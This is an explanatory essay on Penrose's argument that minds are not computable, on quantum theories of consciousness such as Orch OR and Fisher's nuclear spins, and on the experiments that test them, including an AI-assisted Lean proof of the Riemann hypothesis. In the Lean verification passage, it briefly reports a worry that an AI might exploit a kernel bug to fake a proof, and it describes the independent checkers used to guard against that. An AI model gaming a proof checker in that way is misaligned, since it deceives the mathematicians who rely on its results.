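Chalmers blamed the contradiction in Penrose's argument on the claim that my methods are sound. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S", where "believe" means to be certain of something as a mathematician is certain of a proof. If I believed S, I would also believe that I believed it, so my beliefs would contradict each other. If I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I can therefore conclude that I don't believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so I now believe S, and my beliefs do contradict each other. Being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction whether or not one is a machine, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument does not show that the mathematician is not a machine.

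Penrose replied that the contradiction comes from allowing beliefs about everything. He limited the argument to "P-sentences", which state that a particular computation never stops. He imagined a being that asserts a P-sentence exactly when it is true. This being can privately trust its own judgement without contradiction, because the sentence S, which says "I do not believe S", is not a P-sentence when it is about this being. The being therefore never has to assert or deny S. It is not a computer, since it solves the halting problem, but Penrose needed only to show that trusting oneself is not always contradictory.

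The reply does show that, but the limit weakens step 3. F′ gets new P-sentences by combining its extra axiom, "I am F", with statements of the form "if I am F, this computation never stops". Neither the axiom nor those statements are P-sentences. To trust the new P-sentences, the mathematician therefore has to trust F on more than P-sentences, which the limit was meant to avoid.

In the same reply, Penrose gave the simpler argument from Gödel's theorem, rather than this one, as the real reason for rejecting the idea that minds compute.

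### What Gödel concluded

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his own theorem. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. These problems concern whole-number solutions to equations. No program can settle all of them, so if mathematicians could in principle do so, they would surpass every program. Gödel hoped that no problem was beyond the human mind, but he did not claim to have proved it.

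In two 2018 papers, the philosopher Peter Koellner examined the dispute using explicit axioms for truth and for what an idealised mathematician can know. From such axioms he could prove Gödel's either-or conclusion, but not that the mind surpasses machines. He used earlier results by two logicians. William Reinhardt had shown that an idealised mathematician can't consistently know, of a particular program, that it captures everything they can know. Timothy Carlson had shown that they can consistently know that some program does. Together, these results confirm Benacerraf's suggestion in a precise form. Koellner also found that the argument from "I am F" needs a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth itself, the kind that produces paradoxes, and that the argument fails in a natural theory of such truth.

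### From mathematics to physics

If mathematical understanding is not computable, Penrose needs a physical law that isn't computable either. Classical mechanics and the equation that governs undisturbed quantum systems don't supply one, since both are computable for practical purposes. When someone measures a quantum system, its superposition collapses to a single outcome. In the standard theory that outcome is random, and randomness doesn't give anyone insight into arithmetic. Penrose therefore proposes that collapse is a real physical process, connected with gravity, and that its outcome follows a law that is neither random nor computable. The computer scientist John McCarthy summarised this position in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995) as the claim that nobody can understand natural minds or build artificial ones without new physics.

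Penrose chose collapse because physicists have no agreed account of it. They have equations for how quickly such a collapse might happen, but none that make its outcome non-computable. For his proposal to work, the outcomes would also have to let the brain recognize which mathematical statements are true.

The argument faces a further difficulty because Gödel's method also applies to machines more powerful than ordinary computers. Suppose physics gave the brain an oracle, a device that answers any question about whether an ordinary program stops. A computer with an oracle still can't decide, for every program that uses the oracle, whether that program stops, and the five steps with program k prove this in almost the same way. Penrose agrees that the method applies to such machines. But if the argument shows that mathematicians surpass computers, it would seem to show equally that they surpass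 computers with oracles, and the new physics would have to go beyond any such device. It seems more likely that the argument is flawed.

Another of Penrose's motives was that he could not see how a computation could produce conscious experience. Chalmers found it just as hard to see why a quantum process should produce it. If human behaviour turned out not to be computable, a non-computable collapse could help to explain that behaviour, but the existence of experience would be as puzzling as before.

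### Artificial intelligence and the Riemann hypothesis

Whatever the merits of these arguments, computers now do original mathematics, but Penrose did not predict otherwise. In 1996, he doubted that computation could ever account for the mind, "or even for the behaviour of a conscious brain". He also argued that a robot's system of beliefs can't be computational if it is "broad enough to encompass Gödelian reasoning". Both are claims about what machines can do, but they concern the whole range of what a mathematician could establish, not whether a machine could prove a particular theorem.

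The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how closely a formula can predict the number of primes below a given limit. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula predicts about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

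It is also equivalent to a P-sentence, so it belongs to the class of statements that Penrose's argument is about. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is true exactly if every whole number n satisfies

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ),

where σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.8. A program can test one number after another and stop if it finds an exception. The hypothesis states, in effect, that this program never stops.

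On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Anthropic says that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis a few months earlier, though that attempt led to a new partial result about the zeta function. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035, according to a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

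Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One of Claude's suggestions concerned the theta lift, an operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. The proof studies a sum over the numbers up to X, and Claude proposed applying about √X lifts in a row, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. The work ran from 6 October to 16 November.

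Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every inference. The proof ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. There was no conventional paper because written versions came to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), more than anyone could have refereed by hand.

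The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors. Someone can easily give a false or trivial theorem an impressive name, so two independent tools compared what the files prove with the already vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and no extra assumptions.

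That left the possibility of a bug in the kernel. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. The community therefore also ran checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. One of them, Breitner's, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory. By Gödel's second theorem, some such assumption is unavoidable, but mathematicians who work on paper rely on much the same one.

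If a statement has a proof in a formal system, a computer can in principle find one by checking every possible text in order of length. Penrose's argument is consistent with this, because it concerns what can't be proved within a given system. But checking every text would usually take far too long, since with 100 different characters there are 10²⁰⁰ texts of just 100 characters. A useful search needs good judgement about where to look, which people have often attributed to an insight that no machine could have. Claude runs on ordinary digital computers and has enough of this judgement to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, so finding deep proofs doesn't require a non-computable process.

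By Alpöge's account, Claude was ahead at the end, where the problem was hardest, so it is hard to argue that the non-computable part came from Alpöge, who guided the work. Torres also cites a report in Quanta Magazine on 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Claude did learn its mathematics from people, but so do mathematicians, and where a skill came from doesn't affect whether a computer can exercise it.

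The proof does not refute Penrose's claim about understanding. Many mathematicians accept the Riemann hypothesis as proved although they can't yet explain why it is true, and Alpöge has said that he still has to learn much of the mathematics involved. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein used three AI systems to help him begin a readable account. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still lacked full proofs of thirteen necessary claims. A much shorter Lean version, of about 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November, and it too passed Rubinstein's checks.

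Penrose can say that Claude found the proof without consciously understanding it, and a computer can't refute him by proving theorems. But if work of this quality doesn't require understanding, lacking it doesn't limit what machines can achieve in mathematics. His claim about consciousness then depends on whether the brain contains the quantum processes he describes.

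## Could quantum states last long enough in the brain to take part in thought?

For Penrose to be right, a quantum state in the brain has to survive until it collapses by the law he proposes. Physicists usually have to keep such states very cold and isolated, whereas the brain is warm, wet and full of moving electric charges. Most of the argument has therefore been about how long a quantum state could last there.

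### How a superposition is lost

A particle in a superposition of two positions differs from one that is in a single, unknown position. When physicists fire electrons one at a time at a screen with two slits, the electrons gradually build up a pattern of stripes that neither slit would produce alone. The stripes form because the amplitudes for the two routes add up in some places and cancel out in others. The pattern appears only while the amplitudes keep a steady relation to each other, which physicists call coherence.

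Anything that records which route an electron took destroys the interference pattern. A stray gas molecule that bounces off the electron is enough, because the molecule's path afterwards depends on where the electron was. The electron then behaves as if it had taken only one route, chosen at random. This is called decoherence, and it happens whether or not anyone looks at the molecule.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, describes a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain ends the superposition, because it carries away nearly all the information about where the grain is. Slowing a moving grain takes far more collisions, because each molecule carries away very little of the grain's momentum. An object can therefore lose coherence almost at once while losing hardly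 any energy. Tegmark suspected that people who thought parts of the brain were isolated enough for quantum states to last had overlooked this difference.

### Quantum chemistry and quantum thought

The brain is quantum mechanical in the sense that quantum mechanics explains every chemical bond in it. Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues point out in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (2006) that the same is true of a bird's wing, but people can explain flight from the wing's shape, stiffness and strength without mentioning atoms. Similarly, engineers need quantum mechanics to understand the transistors in an ordinary computer, but they design the circuits so that individual quantum events don't affect the results.

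In *Quantum effects in the brain*, Adams and Petruccione (2019) call effects of this kind trivial. In a non-trivial effect, something like superposition or entanglement would improve how a biological process works. In *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, Wiseman and Eisert (2007) suggest counting an effect as non-trivial if it would convince a biologist to take an advanced course in quantum mechanics.

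A quantum state that took part in thought would have to carry information, last long enough for that information to be processed, and then influence which neurons fire. Quantum computing would also require the state to extend over many parts at once. Wiseman and Eisert note that small quantum systems with no coherence between them are together no more powerful than an ordinary computer.

### Collapse in microtubules

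Penrose had no particular part of the brain in mind for his collapse until he began working with Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, in the early 1990s. Hameroff suggested microtubules, the protein tubes, about 25 nanometres wide, that help cells keep their shape. The wall of a microtubule usually consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. The two men named their theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, "reduction" being another word for collapse. It works roughly as follows:

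1. Signals from other neurons influence the states of the tubulins. Each tubulin has two possible states and can be in a superposition of both.
2. The superposition spreads through the microtubules of many neurons and carries out a kind of quantum computation.
3. When the superposition reaches a certain threshold, it collapses by itself. This collapse is a moment of conscious experience.
4. Every tubulin is now in a definite state, and the resulting pattern influences when the neurons fire.

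The threshold comes from gravity. A superposition of two arrangements of matter lasts on average for a time

t ≈ ħ / E_G,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements. For an object in two places at once, it is the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their gravitational attraction, from complete overlap to their actual positions. The more mass there is in the superposition, the sooner it collapses. According to Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, a single isolated electron might last for thousands of years, while a cat would collapse almost instantly.

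The same formula gives the number of tubulins that a conscious moment requires. In *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* (1996), Hameroff and Penrose used a collapse time of 500 milliseconds, because experiments suggested that a stimulus takes about that long to become conscious. They assumed that when a tubulin changes shape, each of its atomic nuclei moves completely clear of its old position. Every nucleus then adds the same amount to E_G, so E_G is proportional to the number of tubulins, n, and the collapse time, t, is proportional to 1/n. They calculated that a collapse time of 500 milliseconds requires about a billion tubulins. The product of n and t is therefore always about 500 million tubulin-seconds, which gives the other rows of this table. The last column uses an estimate from Ma and Wang's *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026) that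 a brain contains about 10¹⁹ tubulins.

| Collapse time | Tubulins in superposition | Share of the brain's tubulins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 milliseconds | 10⁹ | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50 milliseconds | 10¹⁰ | 1 in a billion |
| 25 milliseconds | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 500 million |
| 10⁻⁷ seconds | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 2,000 |

Early versions of the theory often required a superposition to last 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second that many researchers associate with consciousness. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose proposed that it might need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second. They explained the slower rhythm as a beat, like the throbbing sound of two notes slightly out of tune. For example, oscillations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second produce a beat of 40 cycles a second. They described this idea as tentative.

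The new version needs coherence for a much shorter time than a collapse after 25 milliseconds, but in 250,000 times as many tubulins. A larger superposition is easier for its surroundings to disturb, so the change helps less than the shorter time alone suggests. According to Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, the chemist Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues objected that the theory still did not precisely describe the quantum states involved, how they become entangled or how they stay coherent for long enough.

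For a collapse after half a second, E_G is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ joules, 20 trillion times less than the typical energy of a molecule's random motion at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose accept that E_G is far smaller than biological energies, but say that it only sets the time of the collapse and doesn't have to push anything. They also agree that the superposition must be isolated. If it becomes entangled with its surroundings, matter there moves too and can trigger the collapse early. The outcome is then random, which would hide the non-computable influence that Penrose is looking for.

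### Tegmark's calculation

The physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long superpositions in the brain would last. He began with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow in through its membrane and change the voltage across it by about a tenth of a volt. In a fibre 10 centimetres long and a hundredth of a millimetre thick, most of it insulated, this takes about a million ions. In the superposition, each of these ions would be in two positions about 10 nanometres apart, one inside the membrane and one outside.

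A single collision with another ion or a water molecule is enough to distinguish such positions, because the wavelength of the colliding particle is only about 0.03 nanometres. The superposition ends as soon as any of the ions has a collision. If there are N ions and each has Λ collisions a second, this takes about

τ ≈ 1 / (N × Λ).

At body temperature, one ion collides with another roughly every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Among a million ions, a collision occurs about every 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Collisions with water molecules give a similar result.

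For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a place where the electrical polarisation of the tube reverses, in a superposition of two positions along the tube. He ignored collisions with water, since some supporters of quantum theories believe that the water around microtubules is unusually orderly. But a nearby ion feels a slightly different electrical force depending on where the kink is, so its motion records the kink's position. The resulting time is

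τ ≈ a³ √(mkT) / (N g q² s).

Here a is the distance to the nearest ion, m is that ion's mass, T is the temperature, N is the number of elementary charges in the kink, q is the size of one such charge, and s is the distance between the two superposed positions. Boltzmann's constant is k, and Coulomb's constant is g. Tegmark used a temperature of 310 kelvin and about 1,000 charges, and set both a and s to roughly the width of a microtubule, 24 nanometres. The result was about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

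The events in the brain that matter for thought take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times as long as a quantum effect that lasts 10⁻¹³ seconds. Tegmark concluded that neuroscientists can model the brain without quantum coherence, and that a random number generator can supply any quantum randomness. Litt and colleagues add that knowing when neurons fire to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information in their signals. Even barn owl hearing, one of the most precise systems known, is precise only to about a microsecond. A quantum effect lasting 10⁻¹³ seconds would therefore average out as noise.

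### The reply

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed with Tegmark about neurons, but said that Orch OR had never involved superpositions of firing and not firing. They also said that his moving kink came from a different theory. In Orch OR the superposition is between two states of each tubulin, and the atomic nuclei need to move only about the width of a nucleus, which is a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre). They argued that Tegmark's distance s was about ten million times too large, which would make his τ too short by the same factor, because τ is inversely proportional to s.

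Tubulin attracts ions that partly cancel its charge, so they replaced Tegmark's 1,000 charges with tubulin's dipole moment, a measure of how far its positive and negative charges are separated. They also accounted for the way water and other material around the microtubule weaken electrical forces. With all these changes, they obtained a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

This would be long enough for the 2014 version of Orch OR, but not for the collapse after roughly 25 milliseconds that Hagan and colleagues needed. They therefore proposed that microtubules are shielded by a gel, which the protein actin can form from the fluid inside a cell. They suggested that this gel, together with layers of ordered water, keeps disturbing ions hundreds of nanometres away, which would extend the coherence time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. The gel would then turn back into liquid so that the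 microtubules could communicate with the rest of the cell. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply could maintain coherence, as an energy supply does in a laser at room temperature.

Their last objection was to the formula itself. Because the temperature, T, is in the numerator, the formula predicts that coherence disappears faster as the temperature falls. In practice, coherence lasts longer at lower temperatures, which is why physicists cool their equipment.

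### Was Tegmark wrong?

The objection about temperature is correct, but it doesn't affect the result for the brain. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber criticise both sides and show that the formula is an approximation that fails only at very low temperatures. It holds when the uncertainty in the nearby ion's position is much smaller than the ion's distance from the microtubule. At body temperature, Tegmark assumed an uncertainty of about 0.008 nanometres for a sodium ion, compared with a distance of over 20 nanometres. The two would be equal only at about 30 millionths of a degree above absolute zero.

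The distance s matters much more. Rosa and Faber put distances like Tegmark's into Hagan and colleagues' formula and got about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, so most of the disagreement comes from how far the matter in the superposition moves. The original theory gives Hagan and colleagues little support. In their 1996 calculation, Hameroff and Penrose assumed that tubulin moves by 0.2 nanometres, or 200,000 femtometres, which would cut Hagan and colleagues' unshielded time to less than a billionth of a second. A movement of a few femtometres would give almost the same E_G, because the nuclei would already be clear of their old positions.

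Hagan and colleagues also used the dipole moment of a single tubulin, but Orch OR needs at least a billion tubulins in one superposition. If any one of them leaves a trace of its state in its surroundings, the whole superposition loses its coherence, so it should last much less time than a single tubulin's would.

The proposals for shielding are more speculative. Keeping billions of proteins in a superposition of two arrangements is much harder than keeping many light waves in step, as a laser does at room temperature. Hameroff has also suggested that microtubules correct their own quantum errors. Wiseman and Eisert reply that quantum error correction works only if the basic operations fail no more than perhaps once in a thousand times, and that such accuracy is unrealistic in the brain.

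Wiseman and Eisert, like Litt and colleagues, also doubt that evolution would have produced a quantum computer. Quantum computers have the greatest advantage on problems such as factoring large numbers, which an animal has no obvious need to solve. This is a good argument against ordinary quantum computing in the brain, but a weaker one against Penrose, who proposes that the collapse of quantum states provides something no quantum computer has.

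None of these calculations can prove that long-lived coherence in microtubules is impossible, because all depend on simplified models. Rosa and Faber's estimates range from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁹ seconds, depending on the interaction. But the estimates that favour Orch OR rely on tiny movements, single tubulins and unproven shielding. Orch OR would need all of its tubulins to stay coherent together.

### Fisher's nuclear spins

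The physicist Matthew Fisher looked for a part of the brain that would be naturally protected from decoherence. In *Quantum Cognition* (2015), he proposed the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which are common in living cells. A phosphorus nucleus has a property called spin, which makes it act like a tiny magnet. The spin can be up, down or in a superposition of both, so it can serve as a qubit.

Such a superposition involves two directions of the spin, not two positions of the nucleus, so a collision doesn't reveal the spin's direction. Electric fields hardly affect it either, because phosphorus nuclei have the smallest possible non-zero spin, and spins of that size respond only to magnetic fields. In work cited in *Posner qubits* (2018), chemists measured a lifetime of more than an hour for a paired state of nuclear spins in a room-temperature solution.

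Fisher suggested that the spins could influence thought in several steps:

1. A cell splits pyrophosphate, which consists of two linked phosphate groups. The spins of the two phosphorus nuclei are entangled when the groups separate.
2. The phosphates combine with calcium to form Posner molecules, clusters with the formula Ca₉(PO₄)₆. Each contains six phosphorus nuclei, and the surrounding atoms protect them, since nearly all calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin and so produce no magnetic field.
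3. Neurons take in Posner molecules at their synapses. Entangled nuclei can end up in different neurons.
4. Two Posner molecules in a neuron may bind together, depending on their spins. They then break up and release calcium.
5. The calcium makes the neuron release more of the chemical signal glutamate, so the next neuron is more likely to fire. Through entanglement, the firing of separate neurons could become linked.

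This would need entanglement to last long enough for the molecules to move between cells and into neurons. Early estimates were many hours, but later ones are shorter. *Posner qubits* gives an upper limit of 37 minutes under ideal conditions and argues that the true figure is probably much lower. In 2023, Shivang Agarwal and colleagues found in simulations that Posner molecules are less symmetrical than Fisher's mechanism requires, and that entanglement between two of them disappears in less than a second. Even a tenth of a second would be a trillion times longer than Tegmark's figure for microtubules. Agarwal's team also found that a smaller cluster, Ca₆(PO₄)₄, could preserve entanglement for hundreds of seconds. Fisher's idea may therefore work with a different molecule, though he would need to show that the other steps still work.

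Long-lived spins would not necessarily make the brain a quantum computer. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) assumes that Fisher is right and works out which operations Posner molecules could perform in principle. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) argues that the spins might change the rates of some reactions in an otherwise classical brain, but that this would hardly amount to quantum computing.

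Fisher's proposal also does not support a limit in principle on computers. It uses ordinary quantum mechanics, which a Turing machine can simulate, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* suggests that it seems technically possible to build artificial chemical systems whose reactions depend on entanglement, so engineers might even be able to use the same effect.

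## What have experiments on quantum effects in the brain found?

Tegmark and his critics disagree about decoherence because they start from different assumptions, so measurements could settle the matter better than more calculation. Nobody has directly measured how long a quantum state lasts in a microtubule. Echternach argued in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (October 2026) that this measurement should come before any claim about what such states do. Existing experiments are less direct. Researchers have shone ultraviolet light on microtubules, timed how quickly animals lose consciousness, swapped one isotope for another and looked for unusual signals in brain scans.

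### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and releases some of it as a faint glow a few billionths of a second later. Before that happens, the energy can pass to a neighbouring amino acid. *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (Kalra, Benny and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the energy travels. The team, which included Penrose and Hameroff, assembled microtubules in solution and attached a dye that takes energy from nearby tryptophans. The more dye they attached, the sooner the glow faded, and from this they calculated that the energy spreads about 6.6 nanometres. Their simulation of ordinary hopping between amino acids gave only about 1.5 nanometres.

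The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres when the team added the anaesthetic etomidate, and to 5.8 with isoflurane. Supporters of Orch OR count this as a successful prediction, since the theory holds that anaesthetics work by disturbing quantum states in microtubules. The reduction was 12 to 15 per cent, and the team repeated the measurements three to five times.

Kalra and colleagues offer more ordinary explanations. Their simulation used an approximation that becomes inaccurate when amino acids are very close together, which could account for the unexpectedly long distance. The anaesthetics may change how well the surrounding material screens electrical forces, and so weaken the coupling between amino acids. They also think living things are unlikely to use this energy transfer. Even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, whereas Orch OR requires a superposition of at least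 a billion of them.

*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence of quantum states that last up to 5 nanoseconds. But energy could lose all coherence as it hops at random from one amino acid to the next and still take nanoseconds to leave a microtubule, so the time it stays there doesn't show how long a superposition survives.

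Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, looked for superradiance, in which many molecules share one excitation and release it as light much faster than a single molecule would. Less of the energy then has time to escape as heat, so a larger fraction of the absorbed light comes back out. In protein from pig brains, that fraction was 10.6 per cent for tryptophan in separate tubulin units and about 17.6 per cent for tryptophan in microtubules. Free tryptophan gave 12.4 per cent. The microtubule figure is less certain because microtubules scatter light, and the team put it between 15.7 and 19.5 per cent.

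Superradiance would make microtubules glow more brightly, but they might also do so because they lose less energy in other ways. Babcock and colleagues consider this second explanation unlikely, because separate tubulin units glow less than free tryptophan does. They did not measure how quickly the light came out, which would have tested for superradiance more directly. For larger structures they have only simulations. They simulated a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps cells divide. Its brightest state emitted light about 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan when every tryptophan had the same energy. When they let the energies vary by about as much as the thermal energy at room temperature, the factor fell to about 20.

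Both teams worked with purified protein outside the living brain and supplied the ultraviolet light themselves. A photon of the wavelength they used carries over 150 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature, so heat alone would almost never excite a tryptophan. Cells emit extremely weak light, especially under chemical stress, but Babcock and colleagues say its connection with tryptophan networks is far from clear.

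Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, working with living neurons in culture, reports that microtubules resonate at frequencies from thousands to trillions of cycles a second, and that driving these resonances changes when neurons fire. Ma and Wang consider this important if true, but say that other laboratories still need to reproduce the effect and show that it has the quantum properties Orch OR requires. Resonance alone is not evidence of a quantum effect, because ordinary objects such as wine glasses also resonate.

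### Do anaesthetics act on microtubules?

Anaesthetics remove consciousness while much of the brain's activity continues, so finding out what they act on might show what consciousness depends on. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues from two findings that they mainly act on one kind of target. The first is that anaesthetics that dissolve better in olive oil are stronger, even when they are chemically very different. The second is that half a dose of one anaesthetic plus half a dose of another works like a full dose, even when the two have very different effects on a particular membrane channel. Wiest proposes that the common target is microtubules.

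The usual account, given in the review *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals*, is that isoflurane works mainly by strengthening receptors for GABA, a chemical that makes neurons less likely to fire. Wiest accepts that these receptors contribute, because mice whose GABA receptors don't work are somewhat resistant to isoflurane.

Wiest's laboratory tested the microtubule hypothesis in rats. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues put eight male rats under isoflurane 14 times each and timed how long they took to lose the reflex of turning over when placed on their backs. After three to six sessions, each rat received epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. From then on, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to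 lose the reflex, and seven of the eight were slower than before.

The experiment's weakness is that the drug sessions always came last. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, and four rats that never received the drug also slowed, by 69 seconds over about 70 days of sessions. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the delay in the main group, whose drug sessions covered a much shorter period. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, which their estimate of tolerance could roughly account for. A group of rats on the same schedule without the drug would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

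Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, used separate groups of 11 or 12 mice, which avoids this problem. They measured the concentration of isoflurane at which half the mice lost the reflex:

| Drug | Treated mice | Untreated mice | Effect of the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epothilone D | 0.75% | 0.97% | More sensitive |
| Paclitaxel | 1.05% | 0.98% | Slightly less sensitive |
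| Morphine | 1.16% | 0.97% | Less sensitive |

Epothilone D and paclitaxel both stabilise microtubules, yet they had opposite effects. Li and colleagues found that epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study, made mice easier to anaesthetise but did not significantly change how long the anaesthetic took to work. Ma and Wang nevertheless describe the mouse study as broadly replicating the rat result. In *Conscious active inference II*, Wiest writes that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that drugs of this kind interact with isoflurane. The mouse results support that weaker claim, but not the claim that stabilising microtubules protects against anaesthesia.

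The evidence from patients is also mixed. Khan and colleagues summarise a 2015 study of women having breast cancer surgery. Those who had received taxanes, a family of drugs that includes paclitaxel, before surgery had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first cut and needed more opioid painkillers than the other patients. Their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly. The patients' illnesses and medications varied, and taxanes generally reach the brain poorly.

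Even if anaesthetics act partly through microtubules, this would not show that consciousness is a quantum process, because microtubules also have an ordinary role as the tracks along which neurons move supplies to their synapses. Khan and colleagues accept that disrupting this transport could reduce neural activity. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes another chemical route, in which anaesthetics alter tau, a protein that helps hold microtubules together. Wiest replies that isoflurane's known effects on synapses seem to work through other proteins. A quantum explanation would need a measurement in a living brain of some quantum property that disappears when consciousness does, and no one has made one that other laboratories have confirmed.

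### Swapping isotopes

Isotopes of an element have almost the same chemistry but can differ in nuclear spin. If swapping one isotope for another changes an animal's behaviour, nuclear spin may be involved. Xenon suits this test because it is an anaesthetic, hardly reacts with anything, and has atoms so heavy that one extra neutron changes their mass by less than one per cent.

In 2018 Na Li and colleagues gave four xenon isotopes to 80 mice, 20 for each isotope. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* gives the doses at which the mice lost the reflex to turn over, as percentages of atmospheric pressure. The doses were 70 and 72 per cent for xenon-132 and xenon-134, which have no nuclear spin, and 99 and 105 per cent for xenon-131 and xenon-129, which do. This large difference is hard to explain by mass or ordinary chemistry.

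In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) take the result seriously but want it repeated, noting that most biomedical findings don't replicate. They announced plans to test xenon isotopes on fruit flies and on brain organoids, small clumps of human nervous tissue grown from stem cells.

Even if the result holds, a spin effect could be small and local. The usual proposed mechanism is a radical pair, two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The spins of the two electrons influence which chemical reaction follows, and a nearby magnetic nucleus can change those spins. Many researchers suspect that birds use radical pairs to sense the Earth's magnetic field. *Magnetic field effects in biology from the perspective of the radical pair* applies the idea to xenon, which blocks a receptor for the signalling chemical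 glutamate. The spin effect in a radical pair is quantum, but it involves only two electrons at a time and wouldn't make the brain a quantum computer.

The lithium results are harder to interpret. In 2020 Aaron Ettenberg, Fisher and colleagues reported that lithium-6 and lithium-7 affected ketamine-induced hyperactivity differently in an animal model of mania. Lithium-7 is about 17 per cent heavier than lithium-6, so mass could matter much more than it does with xenon. Ma and Wang note that chemists later found slight differences in how the two isotopes affect calcium phosphate in the test tube, and attributed them to mass. Ma and Wang add that nobody has directly linked the animal results to the Posner molecules in Fisher's theory.

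One test of Fisher's theory did not find the effect it predicts. Unlike ordinary calcium-40, calcium-43 has a nuclear spin, which should disturb the phosphorus spins in a Posner molecule. In 2020 Ru Chen and colleagues injected the fluid-filled cavities of mouse brains with a substance that binds calcium, which deepened the animals' anaesthesia. Adding calcium reversed this, and calcium-43 worked as well as calcium-40. This is evidence against Fisher's theory, though one experiment of this kind could miss a small effect. The experiment did not test theories involving microtubules.

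### A sign of entanglement in brain scans?

In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported what they took to be signs of entanglement in the brains of living people. They borrowed their reasoning from proposed experiments on gravity. If two quantum systems become entangled only by interacting with a third, the third can't be entirely classical. In their experiment, the known quantum systems were the spins of hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water, and the third system was an unknown brain process.

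An ordinary MRI scan records signals from these spins. The two researchers changed the scanner's pulse sequence to suppress the usual signals and looked for what remained. They found small bursts of signal in time with the heartbeat, which weakened when people fell asleep. In later work, the pattern of the signals correlated with performance on a short-term memory test. The researchers concluded that some brain process was entangling the spins, and suggested that the brain might use quantum computation.

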